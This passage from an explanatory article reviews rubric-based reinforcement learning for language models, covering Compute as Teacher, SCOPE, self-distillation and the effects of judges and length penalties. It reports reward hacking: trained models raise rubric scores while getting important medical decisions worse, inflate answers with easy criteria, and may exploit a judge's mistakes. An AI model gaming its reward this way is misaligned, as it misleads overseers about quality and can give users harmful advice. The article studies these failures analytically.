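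On 500 HealthBench conversations, the pretrained model's score rose from 26.7% to 29.6%. The instruction-tuned version's score rose only from 40.4% to 41.1%, which could be noise, but it rose from 59.8% to 62.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. No stronger model contributes to the training data. People still chose a suitable collection of texts for each kind of task and wrote the prompts. The researchers also used 100 HealthBench examples, with their physician-written rubrics, as a validation set.

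The passage mattered less to the rubric than one might expect. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write and apply its own rubrics, and checked how often it ranked the model's preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one. It did so in 85% of pairs when the model had the passage while writing the rubric, and in 82% when it didn't. Withholding the passage at that stage lowered the HealthBench score only to about 29%. Withholding it from the question writer as well hurt performance more, so the passage may be most useful as a source of good questions. None of the experiments removes the competing answers, so their contribution is unknown.

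Kwan and colleagues use three copies of one model. A "Challenger" reads a Wikipedia article, runs one to three searches and sets a task. A frozen copy reads the task and the documents and writes three to five criteria. The "Solver" gets only the task and must search for the facts. Training rewards the Solver for meeting the criteria, and the Challenger for setting tasks on which the Solver meets about half of them.

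The criteria can therefore require a fact that has appeared in none of the Solver's attempts, and the Solver still has a way to find it. Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with GRPO on about 9,000 existing prompts, for which stronger models had written the rubrics. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of open-ended tasks:

| Model | Before training | SCOPE | Existing prompts and rubrics |
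|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

These are large gains, and SCOPE roughly matches training on rubrics from stronger models. The HealthBench gains are smaller, between 2.2 and 5.0 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the search tool, since Kwan and colleagues note that the starting model hadn't learned the format for repeated searches. The remaining human input is Wikipedia, the hand-written prompts, and whatever people contributed to the instruction tuning of the starting models.

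Mei and colleagues treat writing a rubric as a research task. A model searches in up to ten steps for facts that a good answer needs and mistakes that answers are likely to make, then condenses its findings into short criteria. In one version, GPT-5 writes the rubrics. In the self-generated version, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writes them, trains on them with GRPO, and writes new ones for the next round.

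| Rubrics from | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 73.8 |
| The model itself, after three rounds | 72.4 | 39.5 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 74.8 |

ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test long research answers, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam. The self-generated rubrics helped most on MMLU-Pro and made no real difference on DeepResearchBench. The 2.5-point gain on ResearchQA is uncertain, because a model trained on third-round rubrics scored from 70.4 to 72.6 depending on how many test questions the researchers used.

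This method uses more outside help than the two self-play methods. The 1,000 training prompts come from existing datasets, 200 of them from HealthBench, and the starting model had learned to search by imitating a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper doesn't name the judge, so it is unclear whether the self-generated version avoids using a stronger model.

Searching doesn't guarantee correct criteria either. For a question about preventing another stroke in a 72-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, the first round's rubric favoured answers that recommended overlapping warfarin with a newer type of anticoagulant. Mei and colleagues point out that this conflicts with standard practice. Taking two anticoagulants together also raises the risk of bleeding. The second round's rubric dropped the advice and gave correct dosing rules instead, which they present as self-correction. This is a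 single case, though, and the first round of training had already used the faulty criterion. They also didn't test rubrics that the same model writes without searching, so their results can't show how much the evidence improves the rubrics.

### What makes a criterion useful

Kwan and colleagues come closest to a definition in their instructions to the rubric writer. Each criterion should be one sentence of no more than about 25 words, contain a single requirement, be specific to the task, and clearly distinguish a good response from a bad one.

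The tuberculosis rubric shows why it is better for each criterion to contain a single requirement. Its first criterion bundles eight pieces of patient information, so under a strict judge a rollout with seven of them scores the same as a rollout with none. If a policy included each piece 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet the criterion only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and luck would largely determine which rollouts passed.

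Splitting the criterion into eight would give partial credit, but because Compute as Teacher counts all criteria equally, the eight criteria on patient details would far outweigh the one on diagnostic tests. Weights could correct this. Huang and colleagues have their model assign them, but the model then has to judge importance as well as content.

A longer list isn't reliably better either. Mei and colleagues trained four models on self-generated rubrics of different lengths. Rubrics with 40 to 50 criteria gave the best average on research tasks, 50.6 against 48.7 for rubrics with 5 to 8. On multiple-choice exams the shortest rubrics did best, 72.8 against 69.0. Rubrics with 15 to 25 criteria did worst on both, so it is hard to find a rule about length in these results.

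A criterion also has to be relevant to what the user asked. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for mistakes in 453 criteria that the pretrained Qwen model had written. It judged only 1% irrelevant and found nothing wrong with 85%. Another 7% were vague, 3% contradicted the source passage, 3% gave too much weight to originality, and 1% repeated other criteria. This is encouraging for a 7-billion-parameter model, but that model could read the question, and the same rate might not hold for an anchor that can't.

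Finally, a criterion has to distinguish between rollouts, which generic criteria often fail to do. Kwan and colleagues compare rubrics for a task about a businessman's plan to build a basketball arena. Qwen3-4B wrote that a response should accurately summarise "financial details and project goals", which almost any answer on the topic could satisfy. Qwen3-8B's rubric required a response to mention the $150 million project and the purchase of a team for $125,000 in 2003. Using the 4B model as the rubric writer in one round of training lowered the average benchmark score by 2.8 points, while moving from 8B to 32B added only 0.5 points.

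Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the tuberculosis rubric also came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and is, if anything, too specific. A complete answer to copy from and instructions to be demanding may make up for a model's lack of ability.

Specific criteria can also fail to separate rollouts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the passage is a biochemistry paper, and the most heavily weighted of the printed criteria requires the names of four bacterial enzymes from it. The criterion is accurate and relevant, but a 7-billion-parameter model answering without the paper is very unlikely to produce a name like "BagYqfB", so probably every attempt fails and the criterion has no effect.

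Kwan and colleagues try to avoid such cases by keeping only tasks on which the Solver's average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. This filter doesn't guarantee that the scores differ. If every attempt meets the same two of four criteria, the average is 0.5, but all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal. Huang and colleagues check for a difference more directly by discarding any question on which the best and worst attempts have the same score.

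However, a criterion that separates rollouts does harm when it checks something incidental. Suppose all eight rollouts for the mastitis note keep the seven required elements and add nothing. Of the three criteria, only the one on abbreviations can then give them different scores. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a dropped "F" would change the policy as strongly as a missing diagnosis.

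## Turning verdicts into rewards and weight updates

In Compute as Teacher, the judge that applies the rubric is GPT-4o, a much larger model than the policy. It checks one criterion per call and writes a brief reason followed by YES or NO. Jayalath and colleagues instruct it to be strict, and to fail any rollout that contains no answer. With n criteria in the rubric, the reward for rollout o is:

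R(o) = (criteria judged met) / n

### A worked example

Jayalath and colleagues illustrate the formula with a question about mildly raised blood pressure and a rubric of five criteria. Suppose the policy writes four rollouts, A to D, and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's symptoms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Suggests lifestyle changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
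| Recommends seeing a healthcare provider | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids a definitive diagnosis | No | No | No | No |
| Has an empathetic tone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.141, so GRPO's formula, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / σ, gives A, B, C and D advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes A's wording more likely and D's less likely, while B and C contribute nothing to the reward-based part of the update because their advantages are zero.

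Only two of the five criteria had any influence, because all four rollouts got the same verdict on the other three. That is fairly typical. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict across a whole group, depending on the dataset and the policy. B and C also tie, even though B sends the patient to a doctor and C doesn't.

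Suppose the judge wrongly credits D with recommending a healthcare provider. The rewards become 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.087. A's advantage rises to +1.73, and the other three each get −0.58. One wrong verdict out of twenty has changed all four advantages. D's penalty shrinks by more than half, and training now pushes against B and C even though their verdicts have not changed.

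If the judge also wrongly failed A on one criterion, every reward would be 0.6 and the formula would divide zero by zero. Training software usually avoids this by adding a tiny constant to σ, which makes every advantage 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

Coarse rewards make such ties more common. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how to combine criteria, rewrote each medical rubric as one all-or-nothing requirement. In about two-thirds of the groups, all responses then received the same reward.

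### The weight update

GRPO adjusts the policy's weights to increase this quantity:

J = average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL

The average runs over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts. A is the rollout's advantage, and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the rollout. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

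Yazdani and colleagues set ε to 0.2, a common choice. Suppose a token in rollout A had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 increases J, but raising it further adds nothing. For a token in rollout D with the same starting probability, lowering it increases J only until it reaches 0.08. The policy then generates new rollouts and r starts again from 1, so clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go.

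The last term limits how far the policy drifts from the initial policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between their token probabilities and is 0 when they are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the term penalizes drift. Jayalath and colleagues use a light penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. With a coefficient of 0.04, the medical models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* stayed close to the untrained model in quality and length, but only because they had almost stopped learning.

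It is slightly unclear where Compute as Teacher applies this penalty. The paper's formula subtracts it from the objective, as above, but its list of settings calls the coefficient "reward-level". If the software subtracts the penalty from each reward before computing advantages, a group of responses with equal rubric scores no longer has exactly equal rewards. Dividing by a very small σ would then turn trivial differences in drift into full-sized advantages.

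Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whichever criteria it helped to meet. D's advice on diet and exercise met a criterion, yet training makes that advice less likely along with the rest of D. These mistakes should largely cancel over many groups, but learning which sentences earned the reward takes a lot of rollouts.

### What the judging costs

For one prompt with eight rollouts and five criteria, Compute as Teacher adds one call for synthesis, one for the rubric and 8 × 5 = 40 for the verdicts. Jayalath and colleagues call the overhead modest, since a yes or no takes few tokens and the calls can run in parallel. However, they also ask the judge, GPT-4o, for a reason, and it is far larger than the models that write the rollouts. They don't report timings.

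Yazdani and colleagues measured how long judging takes with longer rubrics. Each step of their medical training used 32 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and needed about 7,700 calls to the judge, GPT-5.5, or roughly 30 per rollout. Judging took longer than any other stage they measured. Halving the number of criteria judged cut the total time per step by 24–29%, which implies that judging took about half of each step. They ran only eight calls at a time, so running more in parallel would reduce the delay but not the cost of the calls.

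Judging can be inexpensive with a cheap model. In *Autorubric*, which describes a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complicated instructions. Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses against expert-written criteria, about seven per prompt. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. Each step used 32 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, which makes around 95,000 verdicts at just over a hundredth of a cent each.

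The number of steps also mattered in this run. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45, so about half the money went to training that made the model worse. The gain at step 25 is also uncertain, because Rao and Callison-Burch picked that step for having the highest score on those same prompts. When a different judge graded fresh answers, the gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

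A judge can also return all the verdicts on a rollout in one call. This reduces the forty calls in the example to eight, and the judge reads each rollout once instead of five times. Rao and Callison-Burch advise against this, citing earlier evidence that a judge's assessment of one quality affects its verdicts on others. They don't compare the two methods in their training run, so it is unclear how much accuracy the extra calls add.

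Another way to save calls is to skip uninformative criteria. Yazdani and colleagues trained a small network to predict how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones. They judged the most informative criterion first, updated their estimate of each rollout's quality, and used that estimate to choose the next criterion. Judging half the criteria this way gave an average score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full rubrics. When ordinary GRPO used a random half, its score fell by 2.3 points.

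### Weights and penalties

Unlike Compute as Teacher, most systems with ready-made rubrics weight the criteria. They usually compute the reward in the same way as a HealthBench score:

R(o) = Σ wᵢvᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), clipped to between 0 and 1

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. In the blood pressure example, suppose the criterion about seeing a healthcare provider has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1. The rewards become 6/7, 5/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the advantages become +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. B and C no longer tie, and training favours the one that sends the patient to a doctor.

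We can add a criterion worth −4 for telling the patient to stop a prescribed medicine. If B does this, its reward falls from 5/7 to 1/7. If D does it, the sum is −2 and clipping raises the reward to 0, so a second dangerous recommendation would not lower D's reward any further.

Yazdani and colleagues instead give credit for avoiding each pitfall. Without clipping, this produces the same advantages as penalizing pitfalls, because it only adds a constant to every reward in the group and rescales them, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by σ. Unlike penalties, credit for avoidance never needs clipping at zero.

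The equal-weight formula in Compute as Teacher cannot penalize an answer for meeting an undesirable criterion. Jayalath and colleagues warn the judge that a criterion may describe something undesirable, and tell it to report only whether the answer meets the criterion. That suits physician rubrics, which give such criteria negative points. But if the anchor wrote "gives a definitive diagnosis" as a criterion, a rollout would earn credit for giving one. This may be rare, because the anchor is instructed to describe good answers and the prohibitions in the printed examples are worded as things to avoid.

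A criterion's weight expresses its importance, which is different from how informative its verdict is about an answer's overall quality. Yazdani and colleagues tried to account for this informativeness using item response theory, which examiners use to score tests whose questions vary in difficulty. The reward is the level of quality that best explains a rollout's whole pattern of verdicts, so two rollouts that meet equally many criteria can get different rewards. With one Qwen model, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run, so the benefit is far from established.

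Zheng and colleagues noted that easy points can make up for a serious omission in HealthBench's scores, and training can also exploit this weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with weighted sums. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria for whether the reply gets the important decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

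The researchers then changed only how they combined the training criteria:

| Reward | Score on the important decisions |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 36.7 |

No version came close to the untrained model. Larger weights for critical criteria didn't help, although that version also changed some other weights. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss. The single overall score did slightly better, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that their implicit reward beat a weighted sum.

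The benefit of grouping seems to come from no longer rewarding each small item separately, and may not depend on strict scoring. When the researchers rewrote each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, the descriptions worked about equally well with partial credit (36.3) and without it (36.8). The result for groups therefore may not contradict the case against bundling requirements into one criterion, even though a group that counts only when complete is also all-or-nothing.

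### Why answers get longer

Rollout D could gain 0.2 by adding a sentence that recommends seeing a healthcare provider, and it would lose nothing because no criterion in the rubric penalizes length. A policy that can't reliably predict which points the rubric contains can therefore raise its expected reward by including more points that might be in it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training, answers were four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which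 was that the referral not be buried in text.

GRPO may add to the effect because it averages the loss over each rollout's tokens. Each token in a poor 1,000-token reply therefore gets half the penalty of a token in an equally poor 500-token reply.

The effect on answer length varies widely. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO raised the typical answer length by 134% for a small Qwen model and by 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, answers were a third shorter at the chosen checkpoint, perhaps because the criteria tested whether the model had followed instructions. A reward that only penalizes unsupported sentences can also shorten answers. In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), answers shrank within a few steps as the policy learned to avoid mistakes by writing less.

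To control length, Jayalath and colleagues deduct 1 from the reward of any HealthBench reply over 750 tokens. Rubric rewards run from 0 to 1, so even a perfect reply over the limit earns 0, the same as a short reply that meets no criteria. If rollout A ran to 800 tokens, the four rewards would be −0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The advantages would be −1.68, +0.76, +0.76 and +0.15, so training would now reinforce D, even though it has the lowest rubric score in the group.

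Below the limit, a reply can grow from 300 tokens to 750 without losing any reward. Jayalath and colleagues don't report a run without the length deduction, so its effect on their scores is unknown but may be large. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew without limit when researchers removed the length penalty.

A gradual penalty avoids the sudden drop. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty began at 4,096 tokens and rose steadily to 0.5 at 8,192. This evidently didn't stop answers from quadrupling in length, probably because most stayed under the threshold. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely improved the score on important decisions, from 26.0 to 27.1. A model can write shorter answers that still mostly address the easy criteria.

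Penalties can also discourage useful reasoning. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), rubric rewards raised a model's benchmark score from 22.8 before reinforcement learning to 24.6. Adding a penalty for more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning lowered it to 20.9, below the starting score. That penalty applied to the model's private reasoning, not its answer, so a cap on the length of medical replies may not have the same effect.

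Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that depends on length instead of subtracting a penalty. An answer whose reward is 0 still gets 0 however short it is, so the policy can't earn reward for brevity alone. They report that answers grow much less in length than with ordinary GRPO, while performance stays about the same, but they tested the method on human-preference and verifiable rewards, not on rubrics.

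### Training directly on the pseudo-references

Jayalath and colleagues tested whether the policy could learn by copying the merged answers, which would make this procedure unnecessary. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given text token by token. They had the initial policy write eight rollouts for each question, merged them once, and trained on the results.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on pseudo-references | Compute as Teacher |
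|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

On HealthBench, fine-tuning on the merged answers helped Gemma a little and did not help the other two models, even though those answers score higher than ordinary rollouts. This may be because fine-tuning makes the model copy every detail of a merged answer, including its phrasing and mistakes, whereas the rubric rewards only the points that became criteria.

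But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference. The fine-tuned models learned from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning kept producing new rollouts and pseudo-references as the policy improved. Jayalath and colleagues also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, because training all the weights overfitted quickly. Most importantly, reinforcement learning used GPT-4o's verdicts on every rollout, while fine-tuning used no stronger model, so some of the gap could come from the judge.

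Fine-tuning can work well when the answers are good enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers released with a rubric dataset, each chosen from six candidates for its highest rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on the important decisions, above the untrained model's 54.1 and far above every version trained with rubric rewards.

### Using the rubric without a judge

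A rubric can also guide training without producing a reward. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, released by Scale AI in June 2026, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues report that putting the rubric in a model's prompt raised its scores by 31 to 46 points in their tests. They train the model to give the same kind of answers without the rubric.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The student receives only the question and writes one rollout. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, receives the question, the rubric and the student's rollout. At each position in the rollout, the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the rubric requires a recommendation to see a doctor and the student has just finished its advice on diet, the teacher will assign a higher probability to words that begin that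 recommendation. The student gets this guidance at every token, whereas GRPO would give it one number for the whole rollout.

Rezaei and colleagues compared this self-distillation method with GRPO on four Qwen models. GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On average, self-distillation raised medical scores by 6.1 points and GRPO raised them by 5.9. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points. These differences are too small to favour either method, but each medical GRPO run needed about a million judge calls, while self-distillation needed none.

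On the older Qwen2.5 models, GRPO's best checkpoints also wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check the 7-billion-parameter model's medical claims. The share it judged false rose from about 31% to 45% under GRPO and to 35% under self-distillation. GPT-5.4 checked the claims from memory, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

GRPO does better with a better judge. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science, 39.2 to 35.9. Self-distillation can't benefit from a better judge, and what the model can learn from it depends on how well the model uses the rubric before training.

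A similar method was less successful in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where it lowered both Qwen3 models' average scores over seven benchmarks. The paper attributes this to a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, a quarter of the other methods' limit. But Rezaei and colleagues used the same limit for their Qwen2.5 models, which improved, so the limit may not be the whole explanation.

Self-distillation would remove GPT-4o, the only stronger model involved, from Compute as Teacher's training, and the frozen anchor could serve as the teacher. However, Rezaei and colleagues used ready-made rubrics, and a rubric drawn from the policy's own rollouts would probably give the teacher less new information. They also found that the teacher worked better with a rubric than with a complete answer. When they gave it an answer that the same model had written using the rubric, the 7-billion-parameter model's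 best medical score fell from 36.8 to 34.0.

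## How much models improve

Jayalath and colleagues tested Compute as Teacher on three small open models: Google's Gemma 3 4B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They held out 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations for testing and used the rest for training and validation. They trained for up to 1,000 steps per run and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. GPT-4o then graded that checkpoint's replies to the test conversations against the physicians' criteria.

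In the earlier comparison with fine-tuning, scores rose from 0.35 to 0.43 for Gemma, from 0.39 to 0.43 for Qwen and from 0.29 to 0.38 for Llama. The standard errors are about 0.01, so even Qwen's gain is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions. The gains are moderate in practice, however. The earlier haemophilia case has 25 points on offer, so a gain of 0.08 there would be two points, less than any single criterion is worth.

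Jayalath and colleagues list smaller gains for weaker models as a limitation, because the method needs useful rollouts. In their HealthBench results, however, gains were largest for Llama, which started lowest, and smallest for Qwen, which started highest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but an older model like Llama may have more room for easy improvement.

On MATH-500, where the rewards involve no rubric, Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Llama had the largest relative gain, 33%. Qwen started at 0.78 and, after training, scored slightly below the untrained model using synthesis. As in TTRL, the policy was trained on the same 500 problems it was tested on, without their answers. The results therefore show how much a model can improve on a given set of problems, not how well it would do on new ones.

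### Nine times less compute

Jayalath and colleagues also claim that the trained models match or exceed synthesis with one-ninth of the test-time compute. For each question, synthesis requires an untrained model to write eight rollouts and then a merged answer, while the trained policy writes a single answer.

This is a fair rough count. Including the work of reading the eight rollouts would make the saving larger. The count also assumes that the trained policy's answers are no longer than the untrained model's. Rubric rewards often lengthen answers, although the 750-token limit restricts that here.

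The claim doesn't account for the compute used in training. Each training prompt requires eight rollouts, a merged answer and a rubric, which makes ten pieces of text in total. If the batch size of 256 counts prompts, a full run of 1,000 steps produces about 2.6 million pieces. The trained model saves eight pieces per question, so it would have to answer roughly 320,000 questions to save as much text as training produced. A widely used assistant would reach that number quickly, but a research prototype probably never would. Counting GPT-4o's verdicts and the weight updates would raise the number further.

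Training does not reduce the total number of answers generated on MATH-500, because it generates far more than nine for each test problem. Jayalath and colleagues claim a reduction only for HealthBench, for much the same reason.

### Does training beat merging?

Jayalath and colleagues report that the trained policy surpassed the original merged answers in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Even matching them would have been useful, because running the policy takes much less compute than synthesis. They attribute the improvement to a cycle in which a better policy writes better rollouts, which produce better pseudo-references, which improve the policy again. The cycle stops when the rollouts become too similar for merging to add anything.

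Unfortunately, the paper contains two different sets of HealthBench scores for untrained synthesis:

| Model | Trained policy | Synthesis, lower set | Synthesis, higher set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

With the lower set, training beats synthesis for all three models, and Jayalath and colleagues report that the leads for Gemma and Llama are statistically significant. With the higher set, Gemma's lead shrinks to 0.01, well within the noise, and Qwen falls slightly behind. Training would then beat synthesis in at most four of the six combinations.

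The lower scores appear with the training results and the higher ones in the comparison between synthesis and methods that select a rollout, so each comparison uses the set that favours its conclusion. With the lower scores, synthesis would lead the best selection method by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen and tie with it for Llama.

The appendices list prompts, sampling settings and hyperparameters, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Chance is unlikely to be the cause, because the higher set is 0.02 to 0.03 above the lower one for every model. A different limit on the length of the merged answers could explain it, but that is a guess. If the two sets come from different conditions, comparisons within each table could still be fair, and only comparisons across the tables would be misleading.

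The abstract that Jayalath and colleagues published in September 2025 reports that synthesis improves HealthBench scores by up to 12%. This fits the lower set of results, in which Gemma improves by about 11%, rather than the higher set, in which Gemma and Llama both improve by about 20%, so the headline claim has been based on the lower set from the start. The discussion of MATH-500 is less consistent. Synthesis with Qwen scores 0.81 in one table and 0.85 in the other, and the description of the trained Qwen as "slightly behind" is correct only in comparison with 0.85.

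On this evidence, training roughly matches synthesis on HealthBench while using much less compute per answer. The claim that training does better is reasonably well supported only for Llama, where it leads on both sets.

### The same judge in training and testing

GPT-4o both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, a weakness these results share with Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench scores. Training used the anchor's criteria and the test used the physicians', but the same grading errors could affect both. For example, if GPT-4o tends to accept "consider speaking to a professional" as meeting a criterion that asks for urgent referral, training would make that vague wording more common, and GPT-4o would credit it again on the test, although a physician might not.

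Some of the trained policy's lead over synthesis could also come from adapting to GPT-4o, the judge, during training. The merged answers come from an untrained model, which could not have adapted in this way.

A model's score can depend heavily on the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had three judges use the same physician-written criteria to grade Qwen3-32B on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's usual judge, gave it 0.147. Kimi K2, a large open model, gave it 0.250, and Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288. In these tests, the judges that agreed less with physicians gave higher scores.

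A lenient judge would raise scores both before and after training, so leniency alone can't explain the gains Jayalath and colleagues report. The gains would be misleading only if training taught the policy to exploit GPT-4o's particular mistakes. An easy way to check would be to have a different judge grade the same test answers. The MATH-500 results don't test for this, because a program graded them and the rewards there didn't come from rubrics.

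*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) tested whether self-written criteria carry any information, or whether almost any reward would have improved the model. The researchers rewarded a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, using only criteria that the model had proposed itself, with no reward for a correct final answer. The model's reasoning ability improved steadily. When they replaced the rubric scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, it didn't improve, and its performance dropped suddenly at around 200 steps. The scores based on self-written criteria therefore carried a useful signal, at least for reasoning. Medical advice needs different criteria, and this experiment doesn't show how well a model can write those.

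### Research plans and human experts

Human experts offer a better check than a second judge model. In the most thorough study of this kind, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and then paid for 225 hours of expert comparison. Their team overlaps with the one behind Compute as Teacher.

The study's rubrics come from published papers, not from the model's own rollouts. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model, extracted from each paper a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference solution. Claude 4 Sonnet then reduced the criteria to the best ten and chose one example per paper. The rubrics therefore draw on what human researchers learned by doing the work. The study is relevant to Compute as Teacher because its judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy. It tests whether a model can learn from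 its own verdicts when it has good criteria to apply.

One goal is to create a system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements, including a way to decide when to stop revising. Judging a plan is easier than writing one because the policy receives only the goal, while the judge also has the criteria and the reference solution.

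Goel and colleagues found that the small models they could run themselves were too lenient when applying a rubric directly, so they had the judge list a plan's weaknesses first. For each criterion, the judge then checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines on problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. It counted a criterion as met only if it found no violations. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words.

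The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. In the human study, 25 experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each assessment.

| Question put to the experts | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan meets the requirements better? | 77.1% |
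| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The experts' 70% overall preference for the trained model's plans is well established, with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points either way. But they rated those plans only slightly higher in quality, with an average of 7.89 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's plans.

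The three experts were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 goals, and favoured the trained model on 31 of those. This is close to what we would expect if every expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, which would give about 37 unanimous results, with 34 for the trained model. The experts as a group clearly preferred the trained model's plans, but they seem to have agreed very little about which particular plans were better. Goel and colleagues also say that individual comparisons can be quite subjective, and they put more weight on the totals.

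The experts also rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This supports the extraction method, but it isn't evidence about criteria that a small model writes from its own attempts, because these criteria were extracted from much better source material by much better models.

#### Why the plans became less feasible

The experts preferred the untrained model on feasibility nearly two-thirds of the time. They noted that its plans were simpler, but were often vague or violated stated constraints.

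The training record suggests that this happened because the frozen Qwen judge couldn't recognise unnecessary work, so nothing in the reward discouraged it. Goel and colleagues collected verdicts from Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no part in the rewards, as well as from the policy itself. The Qwen judge rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort as training went on, but Claude rated them as less efficient, and the experts' answers support Claude's rating.

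Both judges' overall scores rose at first, but after about step 120 the Qwen judge's score kept rising while Claude's no longer rose with it. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the Qwen judge to score them too highly. They used the checkpoint from step 100 for their main results.

The policy supplied its own rewards, but the researchers relied on a stronger model to decide when to stop, so the experiment is somewhat less self-sufficient than it first appears. Based on the Qwen judge's scores alone, they would have had no reason to stop. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a company training the strongest available model would have no stronger judge and would need human experts to make this decision.

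#### Which parts of the method mattered

Before the main run, they tried variations on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. The scores are the percentage of criteria that Claude judged the plans to meet:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
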